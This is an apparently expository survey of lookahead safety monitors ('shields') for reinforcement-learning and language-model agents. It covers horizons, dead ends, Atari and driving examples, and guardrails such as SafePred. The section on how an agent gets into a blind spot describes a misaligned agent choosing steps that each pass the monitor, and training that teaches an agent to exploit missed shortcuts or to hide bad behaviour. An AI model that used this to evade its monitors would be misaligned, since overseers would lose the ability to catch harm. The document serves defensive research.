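# Whether a capable agent can steer around a monitor that looks ahead

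## What a lookahead monitor checks and where it can be blind

A lookahead monitor is a safety check on an artificial agent's actions. Before an action takes effect, the monitor forecasts its consequences over a limited number of future steps and blocks it if the forecast includes harm. Researchers have built such monitors for simulated drones, programs that play video games and, more recently, language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, editing files or operating a computer. Every forecast stops at some point, and most contain errors, so an agent could pass every check and still cause harm. Safe reinforcement learning, control theory, game theory and computer security are all relevant to when that can happen and which monitor designs rule it out.

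Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In a self-driving car, the agent is the driving program. A state is the situation at one moment, here the car's position and speed, and an action is what the agent does next, such as braking. The policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that the agent uses to pick its next action. For a language-model agent, the situation includes everything that has happened so far, so *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting abnormal agent behaviour, defines the policy as a map from the history of interactions to the next action. An unsafe state is one the designer has labelled as harm to avoid. The horizon, written H, is the number of future steps the monitor forecasts.

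Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the need for foresight with the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Each step lasts one second, the only unsafe state is "over the edge", and the monitor forecasts a single step (H = 1). At 45 metres from the edge, the driving program proposes to keep its speed. The monitor allows this because the forecast puts the car 25 metres from the edge. At 25 metres, it allows the same proposal because the forecast leaves 5 metres to spare. At 5 metres, the forecast shows a fall and the monitor blocks the action, but the car can no longer stop in time.

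At the 25-metre mark, the car entered a dead end, a state that is not yet unsafe but from which every continuation leads to an unsafe state. A blind spot is a set of situations that the monitor approves even though harm follows. For the proposal "keep speed", this monitor's blind spot runs from just under 60 metres down to 20. A three-step forecast at 45 metres would have caught the error, because even full braking from 25 metres carries the car over the edge within two more seconds.

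### One monitoring cycle

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for language-model agents. The agent proposes an action. The monitor passes that action, the current context and the written safety rules to a world model, a model, usually learned, that predicts what follows an action. The world model returns a verdict on whether the future state is risky, the rules that state would break, and a written reason. A gate uses this output to allow or block the action. If the gate allows it, the action runs and its real result enters the context. If the gate blocks it, the environment doesn't change, and the agent receives the feedback and proposes another action, which is also checked. For example, an agent blocked from publishing a report that contains private identifiers would have to propose a redacted version,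 which would need its own forecast. The loop ends when an action passes or the limit on checks is reached.

The gate compares a score with a threshold, and designs differ in how they compute the score. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) samples 512 imagined futures from a learned world model and counts those without a violation. It tolerates a 10% risk of violation but subtracts 9 percentage points for estimation error, so an action passes only if at least 99% of the futures (507 of 512) are free of violations. Otherwise, a second policy trained only to avoid violations picks the action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. A high score for immediate hazard blocks the action outright. A high combined score, which includes risk built up over earlier steps, puts the action on hold and triggers a cautious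 intervention.

Sending an action back for revision lets the task continue, but it also gives the monitor more chances to be wrong, so the limit on revisions affects safety as well as cost. If a monitor misses 2% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten harmful proposals gets through is about 18%.

### What different monitors inspect

A shield is a monitor that forbids or replaces unsafe actions while the agent trains or runs. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish shields that give the agent a list of safe actions from shields that replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Classical shields don't limit how far ahead they check. Their designers start with the set of unsafe states and work backwards, adding every state from which the environment could force the agent into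 the set, until there are none left to add. This requires a complete, conservative model of everything relevant to safety. A lookahead shield instead simulates futures only from the current state and for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Bounded-prescience shielding, for example, searches the futures of a video game in the game's own simulator. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the horizon on a quantity such as the length of the mission, the battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes.

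Predictive guardrails do the same job for language-model agents, where nobody can write down a complete model of the environment. They query a learned model, often a second language model that describes the consequences in prose. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such guardrail for agents that operate a computer. The horizon of these predictions can be vague. In the mode that Zhao and colleagues call direct, the world model predicts the next change and then summarises risks that may emerge later, without working through the steps between. A prediction such as "this may break other services" covers no definite number of steps, so one cannot say in advance which harms lie beyond the horizon.

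Intrusion detectors compare recent events with a record of normal behaviour and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. NIDES, a detector from SRI, a research institute in California, learns a profile of what is normal for each user, group and remote host and flags significant deviations. Other detectors examine short stretches of activity. One of these, stide, compares brief runs of a program's requests to the operating system with runs recorded earlier. *TrajAD* (2026) applies the approach to language-model agents, using a detector that checks at intervals whether the run so far looks normal and halts the agent before the next step if it does not. These systems do not forecast, but many of them judge a limited window of events and miss harm whose signs do not fit within it, much as a forecast misses harm beyond its horizon.

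### Four sources of blindness

In the car example, the harm lies beyond the monitor's horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the same problem with a robot that looks two squares ahead. The robot avoids a nearby vat of acid, but it cannot determine that a conveyor belt leads unavoidably into another vat. The obvious remedy is to look further ahead, but for a monitor with an exact simulator this takes more computing time, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step.

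A monitor that uses a learned model can make wrong forecasts even inside its horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that sampling from such a model estimates the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε, with high confidence, if there are enough samples and the model's error in predicting any single step is at most ε/n. (They measure that error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to the same event.) For a margin of 0.09 over 30 steps, the permitted error per step is 0.003, and doubling the horizon halves it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they expect that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. Still, it explains why designers cannot simply extend a learned forecast until it covers everything.

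The errors also follow patterns. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that safety critics, networks that estimate how close an action brings a robot to failure, learn mostly from the actions of a cautious policy. If that policy never grasps a bag, the training data contain little about dragging the bag along a table, yet the critic has to judge this kind of action once the robot starts work. For language-model agents, Zhao and colleagues found that several of the world models they tested caught markedly fewer risky cases beyond the first forecast step, even where overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. They also tried running each candidate action in an isolated copy of the environment instead of forecasting its result. This local verification showed exactly what the next action would do, but later violations remained. One agent's safety score was 84.7 out of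 100 with local verification and 85.1 with the ordinary learned forecast.

Harm can also spread over many small steps, none of which would justify a block on its own. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. Könighofer and colleagues give a numerical example in which an agent makes four moves, and at each it can choose a safe action or one that carries a 10% risk of disaster. The designer wants to keep the total risk at or below 10%, which permits one risky move. A shield that checks at each move only whether the agent could still keep the remaining risk within 10% will allow the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose safe actions afterwards. If the agent takes the risky action all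 four times, the total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The shield's forecast is correct at every step, but its rule doesn't count the risk already taken.

The remaining blind spot is harm that the designer never labelled or that the monitor cannot observe. In their tests on a racing game, Goodall and Belardinelli define safety as not crashing the car, so the shield protects only against crashes. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision but cannot ensure that the vision system classified the obstacle correctly. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield won't stop the agent from reaching it. Looking further ahead or predicting the effects of each action more accurately does not help with a missing label.

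### How an agent gets into a blind spot

The simplest way for an agent to cause harm is by accident, which requires no attacker. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, call it a mistake when an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that break a safety constraint stated many turns earlier, under benign conditions, and report a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5. They also prove that a violation eventually occurs with probability one if its chance at each step, after a safe run so far, stays above a sequence whose sum is infinite. A constant 0.1% chance per step meets that condition, and so does a chance that shrinks as slowly as one divided by the number of steps.

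Training can also lead an agent into a blind spot without the agent intending it. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy purely for reward while a learned filter corrects its unsafe actions, and the policy adapts to those corrections. In support of this approach, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter converges to the best safe policy, as long as the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. The learned filter in *FAITH* only approximates such a filter, so the guarantee does not carry over to the system in use. The agent learns to maximise reward in the environment as altered by the filter, so if the filter misses a dangerous shortcut that earns more reward, the agent will tend to learn and repeat it. Shah and colleagues raise a related worry that using a monitor's verdicts as a training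 signal could teach an AI system to hide bad behaviour rather than drop it.

Deliberate planning requires more of the agent, which must have a goal that conflicts with the designer's, some idea of what the monitor checks, and enough foresight to choose a series of steps that each pass. Shah and colleagues classify such cases as misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and treat the AI as the adversary. Guardrail research has mostly made milder assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume a non-malicious agent, and Lin and colleagues trace risk to unsafe user requests, outside attacks and imperfect reasoning, but not to an agent planning against its own monitor.

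*DreamGuard* intervenes before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. If an agent drifts into trouble without regard to the monitor, that figure is a fair estimate of the monitor's protection on similar tasks. But an agent that chooses its course by what gets past the monitor is not a random draw from those runs. Protection then depends on whether the other 3.7% contain a course the agent can recognise and follow, which a test on ordinary runs does not measure. Calibration has the same limit, because Lin and colleagues set their thresholds on safe runs. This controls how often harmless behaviour sets off an alarm but does not limit how harmless a harmful run can look. Training falls somewhere between accident and planning, since thousands of rewarded attempts amount to a search even though no single attempt involves a plan.

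Shen and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The first reminds the agent of constraints it has forgotten, which helps if the agent overlooked a rule but not if it intends to get round it. The second, a fixed audit of each action before it runs, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it still has to cover the harm in question. Shah and colleagues list shields and ordinary testing among the remedies for mistakes. For misalignment, they keep monitoring but take the rest of the defence from computer security, treating the AI system as an untrusted insider and restricting its access.

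## How every step can pass while harm becomes unavoidable

In the cliff example, the monitor approved another second at full speed when the car was 45 metres from the edge. Its forecast was correct and the designer had labelled the harm, yet the approval made going over the edge unavoidable. When forecasts are exact, as here, we can work out when such approvals can happen and how far ahead the monitor must look to prevent them.

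Suppose every action has one certain result. A state passes a check with horizon H if at least one H-step path from it visits only safe states. An action passes if it is the first step of such a path. The blind spot at horizon H is the set of dead ends that pass. Roboticists call dead ends inevitable collision states, a term from Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004).

The smallest example has three states and comes from *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on switching between a trusted and an untrusted controller. In the first state, the trusted controller stays put and the untrusted one moves to the second state. From the second state, both controllers lead to the third, which is unsafe. A one-step check approves the untrusted controller's move because the second state is not itself labeled unsafe, even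 though harm is unavoidable from there.

A longer horizon can shrink the blind spot but never enlarge it, because every safe path of H + 1 steps begins with a safe path of H steps. It also never rules out a state from which the agent can stay safe forever, since such a state passes at every horizon. The backward calculation behind classical shields removes the same states in the same order, so the states that remain after H rounds are exactly those that pass an H-step forecast. In this deterministic setting, a lookahead shield is therefore a classical shield whose calculation stops after H rounds.

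In a finite system, a long enough lookahead removes the blind spot. Let N be the number of safe states. A safe path of N steps visits N + 1 states, counting the start, so it must visit some state twice. The agent can stay safe forever by repeating the actions between those two visits, so the start was not a dead end. Therefore, once H reaches N, no dead end passes the monitor's check.

Counting only the dead ends gives a tighter bound. Every safe state reachable from a dead end is also a dead end, so if there are D dead ends, a safe path starting from one has at most D − 1 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli's conveyor belt example shows that this bound can be exact. If the belt has ten squares and no way off, a robot on the first square has nine safe moves left, so that state passes a nine-step forecast and fails a ten-step one. To keep the robot off the belt, the forecast must look eleven steps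 ahead, because stepping onto the belt is the first step.

If the monitor's horizon H is too short, it still raises an alarm, but only when fewer than H safe steps remain. On the ten-square belt, extending the horizon from three steps to six makes the alarm sound three squares earlier, but the robot is already on the belt in both cases.

With infinitely many states, there may be no horizon that is long enough, because there could always be a longer belt. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work with continuous states and rule this out by assuming that harm always follows within some fixed number of steps, H*, after entering a dead end. A planner with a perfect model and a long enough horizon can then avoid dead ends as well as unsafe states, even though nobody has listed the dead ends in advance.

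### How far ahead a car has to look

At a top speed of 20 metres a second, the same car needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop under full braking. Suppose a wall is 35 metres ahead and the monitor forecasts 2 seconds. Under full braking the car covers 20 × 2 − ½ × 5 × 2² = 30 metres in that time, so a safe path exists within the forecast and the state passes. But the car is still moving at 10 metres a second and needs another 10 metres to stop, with only 5 left. It hits the wall about 0.6 seconds after the forecast ends.

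For a car at speed v with braking rate a, the blind spot of an h-second forecast is a band of distances (v − ah)²/2a wide, as long as h is no more than v/a. This width is the stopping distance minus the distance the car covers in h seconds of full braking. At 20 metres a second, with a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the band is 22.5 metres wide for a 1-second forecast, 10 metres for 2 seconds, 2.5 metres for 3 seconds and zero for 4. A forecast as long as the car's top speed divided by its braking rate therefore removes the blind spot at every speed the car can reach.

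The four seconds have to start when the proposed action ends. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and the driver proposes to hold speed with the wall 59 metres away. A forecast of 4 seconds in total includes 1 second at full speed and 3 of braking. The car travels 57.5 metres in that time, so the action passes, but after the first second the car is 39 metres from the wall, one metre less than it needs to stop. A 5-second forecast would show the car hitting the wall.

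*Road User Position Prediction in Urban Environments via Locally Weighted Learning* (2022) derives the same minimum horizon for emergency braking from friction, as the initial speed divided by μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, points out that the region of dead ends grows with the square of the speed, so it grows faster than the required horizon. Doubling the car's speed doubles the horizon it needs but quadruples its stopping distance.

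The same textbook section notes that systems without drift, which stay where they are when nobody applies a control, have no dead ends of this kind. One step of lookahead is enough for these systems. The section also describes a car that cannot reverse out of a blind alley. The car is trapped, but it can stop and stay safe for ever, so the alley is not a dead end in this sense and a safety check need not keep the car out.

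Some driving tests measure how often a warning comes too late. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts obstacles into the path of simulated cars and marks a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking rate up to 8 metres per second squared prevents it. With half a second of warning, collisions were unavoidable in 22% of the cases in one of its two datasets and 28% in the other. With the longer warnings it tested, none were. *Dual Stress* (2026), a paper on monitoring a car's route planner, scores alarms against the last moment at which braking still works. It finds that moment by dividing the braking rate the car needs by the highest rate it can manage. A ratio above 1 means that braking alone cannot prevent the crash. For the car 35 metres from the wall, the ratio is 5.7 to 5, or 1.14. Where such a formula exists, it identifies the dead end immediately, without a forecast.

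Most systems have no such formula. Control engineers face this problem in model predictive control, where a controller plans a limited number of steps, carries out the first and plans again. They want a guarantee that if a valid plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) explains that planning far enough ahead provides this guarantee if the model is exact, but that in general nobody can know how far is enough. The usual alternative is to require each plan to end in an invariant set, a set of safe states that the controller can keep the system in forever.

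A less demanding fix is to penalise plans that end badly. *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (2023) addresses the case where a vehicle's speed avoids collisions for the whole plan but causes one immediately afterwards. It adds a penalty that rises steeply as the time to collision at the end of the plan gets shorter. This discourages such plans but does not forbid them.

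*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, from certain regions of starting states, a controller will always have a valid plan, even when plans are not required to end in a prescribed set of states. The method adds a weighted stretch of extra steps to the cost of each plan. The regions grow with the weight, and for a large enough weight they include any state from which the controller can reach a chosen neighbourhood of its target within the horizon. The result requires a condition on the extra steps to hold near the target, so it suits a machine that has to settle at a known resting point better than an agent with open-ended tasks.

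### Which continuations have to be safe

The monitor described so far passes a state if *some* continuation is safe. A monitor can instead forecast what the agent itself would do next, as Goodall and Belardinelli's shield does by running the agent's own policy in a learned model, or it can require *all* continuations to be safe. These tests differ greatly in how much they block. Suppose the car is travelling at its top speed of 20 metres a second, and its driving program would brake gently, by 2 metres a second every second. The table gives the distance beyond which the wall must lie for the state to pass each test. The car's real limit is 40 metres.

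| Forecast | Some continuation is safe (full braking) | The agent's own continuation is safe (gentle braking) | All continuations are safe (including full speed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 36 m | 40 m |
| 4 seconds | 40 m | 64 m | 80 m |
| 10 seconds | 40 m | 100 m | 200 m |

A figure below 40 metres means the rule has a blind spot, and a figure above it means the rule blocks the car needlessly. Under the first rule, a longer forecast raises the limit to 40 metres but no further. The other two rules close the blind spot with a shorter forecast, but as the forecast gets longer they block more and more states from which the car could easily have stopped. With an unlimited forecast, the third rule would block the car whenever there was a wall anywhere ahead that it could hit.

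The second rule also depends on how the agent is predicted to behave. If the driving program would hold its speed, the car already fails a 2-second forecast at 40 metres. If it would brake fully, the verdicts match the first rule's, and the car passes at 35 metres. If the program acts differently from the forecast, perhaps because further training has changed it, the check shows only that some safe continuation existed.

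Even the strictest rule misses a harm that is more than H steps away on every path. On the conveyor belt, every continuation from the first square is safe for nine steps, so that state passes all three rules with a nine-step forecast. Being stricter about the agent's choices does help when the agent might waste its chance to escape.

When someone else is also acting, the monitor's calculation depends on which of their actions it allows for. The agent needs at least one good response to each of those actions. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) computes the states from which a robot car cannot avoid colliding with a human-driven car. This set of states is largest when the calculation allows for everything the human's car can physically do. Predicting the driver's style narrows the range of manoeuvres and shrinks the set, but the result then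 relies on the prediction.

### Five steps of foresight in Atari games

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, applied the first rule to agents that play games for the Atari 2600 console. Their bounded-prescience shield uses the game's own emulator, so its forecasts are exact. (The paper's introduction describes the stricter rule, under which all continuations of an action must be safe, but the formal definition asks for only one.)

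They first wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, each of which marks certain states as unsafe. Some depend on the number of lives or the score, and others on coloured pixels. For example, one property forbids overheating the gun in Assault, and another forbids stepping off the court in Double Dunk. They called a property shallow if every violation comes at most ten frames after a state from which the player could still have avoided it. This is Thomas and colleagues' assumption with the limit set to ten frames. They called a property minimal if a player must satisfy it to score even 10% of the human reference level.

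The researchers tested seven trained agents without a shield on all 43 properties, using 30 different starts for each combination of agent and property. The agent satisfied the property every time in only 72 of the 301 combinations. For 24 properties, every agent had at least one violation, and only four properties held for all agents. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but they did not learn to avoid rare failures from the game's rewards.

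The researchers then added a shield with H = 5 to two of the agents, DQN and IQN, without retraining them. At each step, the shield picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin a safe five-step path. With the shield, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties. The shield also repaired harder properties that an agent had already satisfied in most runs. But every run still violated 26 of the 43 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN, as it had without the shield.

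Since the emulator's forecasts are exact and the games are deterministic after the start, a run can go wrong under this shield only if the game began in a dead end or the agent entered one that a five-step forecast didn't detect. The second case happens in the bowling game. The property Bowling:no-hit forbids missing all the pins, but the ball misses them hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. The shield allows the bad throw because nothing goes wrong within five steps. By the time the forecast includes the miss, the player can no longer control the ball.

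When no safe path is left, the shield returns control to the agent's original policy. If the forecast is exact, no choice can then prevent the violation. Some choices may still delay it or make it less serious, as braking does for a car that is going to hit a wall anyway, but a yes-or-no safety label cannot rank those choices.

Searching much further ahead was infeasible. The console has 18 possible actions, so there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, five-step paths and about 3.6 trillion ten-step paths. The shield rarely has to search them all, because it first tries the agent's own continuation and looks for alternatives only if that leads to a violation. It also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next. These shortcuts reduce the computation in ordinary play, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the horizon. The guarantee for finite systems doesn't help either, because a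 horizon equal to the number of safe states could be a number with hundreds of digits. The game's memory alone holds 128 bytes, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations.

Later shields sampled futures instead of listing them all, so the computation grows in proportion to the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli report that one earlier sampling design, latent shielding, looked 15 steps ahead in a learned model. They extend that horizon by using safety critics to estimate the danger remaining at the end of each simulated path. The resulting forecast covers many more steps than an exact five-step forecast, but it is approximate.

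### When actions have uncertain results

If each action can have several results, the monitor has to compare probabilities, and an unlimited horizon is no longer ideal. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that over an infinite future, the probability of a violation is often one, whatever the agent does. All actions then look equally bad. A finite horizon lets the monitor tell them apart and limits how much the model's errors can add up.

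Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, analyse a shield of this kind, which allows an action if the probability of harm within n steps is at most λ, assuming the best possible behaviour after that action. They prove that if the agent starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action, the probability of harm over a run of n′ steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′. With λ at 1% and a run of 100 steps, the bound is about 63%.

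The lookahead n does not appear in this bound. However far the shield looks ahead, it does not count the risk already taken, so it can approve a risky action at every step, as in Könighofer and colleagues' four-move example. More lookahead may still make the agent safer in a particular system, but it does not improve the guarantee that holds for every system.

The guarantee also fails if the agent reaches a state in which the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues call such states stuck and construct a system in which an agent that takes only allowed actions is almost certain to reach one. A longer lookahead or a different λ removes the problem in their example, but they show that there is no general limit on the probability of getting stuck. If the system can abort or return to manual control, they suggest doing so when the agent gets stuck. They also recommend measuring, before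 deployment, how often this happens.

Other designs always allow the safest available action so that the agent never gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues object that the safest action in a given state may still be entirely unsafe.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) criticise yes-or-no shields, including the Atari one, for assuming perfect sensors. Their alternative makes each action more or less likely according to its probability of being safe. They prove that, under their safety model, the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. In their driving example, however, the safety model covers only the next state, so the shield doesn't reduce the probability of an action that leads into a dead end if the danger appears only after that state.

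### What happens when the horizon grows

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the horizon directly in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent knows which states can follow which, but must learn the probabilities as it goes. Every 1,000 episodes, the method updates its estimates and computes a new shield from them. The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the whole horizon with at least 95% probability, on a pessimistic reading of the estimates. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

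They varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps in five small simulated environments and trained 100 agents for each setting. Changing the horizon had a strong effect in two of the environments. In *crossroads*, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. In *gravity*, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. Later checkpoints are more dangerous. The table shows how often the final policy ended in harm and its average reward.

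| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 40.1% | 9.57 | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, the final policy had the same failure rate and reward with a shield that looked 75 steps ahead as with no shield. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the length of the road, the unsafe runs disappeared. If the 40.1% risk were spread evenly along the road, about ten steps would exceed the 5% limit, so most of the danger presumably lies towards the far end. A designer who tried horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps would have seen no sign that a longer one could work.

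In *gravity*, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward. The longer horizon explains only part of that loss. With a 100-step shield that used the true probabilities, the agent got a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of runs were unsafe. With learned probabilities, the reward was 8.27 at nearly the same level of risk. Much of the lost reward at that horizon therefore came from treating uncertain estimates pessimistically.

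A longer horizon barely changed the failure rate in the other three environments. Episodes in *aircraft* end after 20 steps, so looking further cannot help, and the rate stayed at 8.2% or 8.3%. In the remaining two, it moved between about 3% and 5% with no steady trend. How much a longer horizon helps depends on how late the harm arrives in each environment, so results from one cannot be used to set the horizon for another.

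Longer horizons can also make a monitor worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a network trained to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall within a set number of steps, called the horizon. The network predicts this directly, so a longer horizon does not add paths to search. It was trained on flat ground and tested on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. Shorter horizons missed falls that took several steps to develop. At 50 steps, the training labels were noisier and the network overestimated the risk of falling in unfamiliar conditions. The action shield then intervened so often that the robot earned less reward and sometimes fell more.

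A longer horizon also makes interventions more frequent in monitors that compute which states a vehicle can reach. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) studies a monitor that hands an autonomous vehicle over to a safety controller when a collision is possible. A longer horizon reduces the chance of a collision, but the safety controller then drives much more of the time.

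Designers can also let the monitor look further ahead by making each step longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) works with options, ready-made skills that each take many small actions. Its method learns the probability that a whole skill will run safely and uses it to decide which skills the agent may start, without simulating the steps in between. Harm that appears late in a skill then counts against starting it. A skill that ends safely but leaves the agent where harm is unavoidable would still pass, unless the learned probability also covers what happens next.

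## How reliable forecasts are for AI agents

The shield for Atari games used the console's own emulator, so its forecasts were exact. An agent that operates a computer has no such simulator. It sees a screenshot, or a list of the buttons, menus and text on the screen. Much of what its actions change is on other people's machines, which a monitor cannot inspect or copy. Other people act at the same time, and an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or an email. The monitor often cannot try an action and then undo it. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, lists purchases, privacy leaks and deleted data among the possible results of one wrong tap.

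Designers therefore ask a language model what would happen. Its training data contain many descriptions of what follows when someone saves a file, upgrades a program or sends a message, so it can serve as a world model without anyone having to specify how the environment works. But its forecasts are in prose, and Goodall and Belardinelli's condition on the error of each step applies to probabilities. Researchers can't calculate the accuracy of prose forecasts in advance, so they have to measure it.

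### How SafePred checks an action

Chen and colleagues built a monitor, SafePred, to catch delayed harm. In their example, an agent has to get a project's code running and upgrades the computer's main installation of Python, a programming language. The code then runs, and a check of the current screen finds nothing wrong. But other system tools relied on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system.

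Before the agent starts, a language model extracts rules from written safety documents and merges those that overlap. The designers also add a general rule against actions that do not serve the user's task. At each step, the world model receives the rules, the user's task, the agent's current plan, a description of the current screen, the proposed action and the latest steps of the run (up to seven in the experiments).

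It answers all the questions in one prompt. It predicts the immediate change on the screen, such as a dialogue box opening. It also predicts whether, in the longer term, the action will bring the task closer to completion, create an obstacle, do something irreversible or lead away from the goal. Then it lists the rules that these consequences would break and explains why. A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score, and the action may run if the score is at or below a threshold, which is 0.7 in the paper's worked cases.

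If the score is too high, the world model outputs a description of what would go wrong and an alternative, and the agent proposes another action. The agent also rewrites its plan so that the warning still applies in later steps. In one case, an agent wrote a script that needed an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would type the literal word "password" at the prompt, and the action scored 0.8. After the action was blocked, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

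SafePred makes a single judgement about long-term risk instead of simulating the future one step at a time, a method known as a rollout. Chen and colleagues point out that world models usually learn to predict only the next state. When a model builds each prediction on the last, the predicted states drift away from the real ones. New risks can also appear at any point in a live environment, such as when the agent opens a page containing planted instructions, and a rollout of limited length may miss them. A single judgement avoids the drift, but it cannot foresee such events either. It is also harder to check, because it leaves out the steps that connect the action to the predicted harm.

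The threat model assumes that the agent is not trying to get harmful actions approved, though it may reason badly and attackers may influence what it sees.

### What SafePred's results rest on

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o agents on two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers desktop programs such as a browser, an office suite and a code editor. WASP tests agents on code-hosting and forum websites that contain planted malicious instructions. The main comparison was with HarmonyGuard, a monitor that judges each action against the rules without forecasting. Both monitors used the language model Qwen3-Max.

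| | OS-Harm: kept to the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: kept to the rules | WASP: completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improves both safety and task completion, which is unusual for a monitor. Much of this is probably due to its feedback, which includes what the agent should do instead. SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as an agent with no monitor and took about three times as long, which is roughly as long as HarmonyGuard took.

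The results provide less evidence about long-term forecasting. Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk. On OS-Harm, 44 of the 100 tasks carry long-term risks, and the agent kept to the rules in 41 of these with no monitor, 41 with HarmonyGuard and all 44 with SafePred. The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm on this benchmark is therefore a difference of three tasks. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the long-term tasks as 35%, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the short-term successes leaves 11 of 44 completed, one more than with no monitor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

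Several monitors labeled each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

### Other ways to forecast

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train one language model both to forecast and to judge. Given the start of a run, the model writes eight summaries of what the agent might do next. For each summary, it then gives eight verdicts on whether the run is safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. Training rewards verdicts mainly for being correct. The reward for a summary is

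½ × (similarity to what happened next) + ½ × (average reward of the verdicts that used it).

The second term encourages the model to forecast the details that matter for the verdict. The training data are 75,180 examples from simulated runs, labeled by GPT-5.5. Xiong and colleagues call the resulting monitor VANGUARD.

Across four benchmarks, an average of 7.1% of attacks and other unsafe runs succeeded against VANGUARD, compared with 39.7% with no monitor. The average for six other defences was 23.0%, which gives the paper's headline gain of 15.9 percentage points, but that average includes one defence that barely helped. The best of the six was the language model VANGUARD was trained from, used as a monitor without that training. It let through 16.0%, which is 8.9 points more than VANGUARD. VANGUARD did not reduce the agent's success on harmless tasks.

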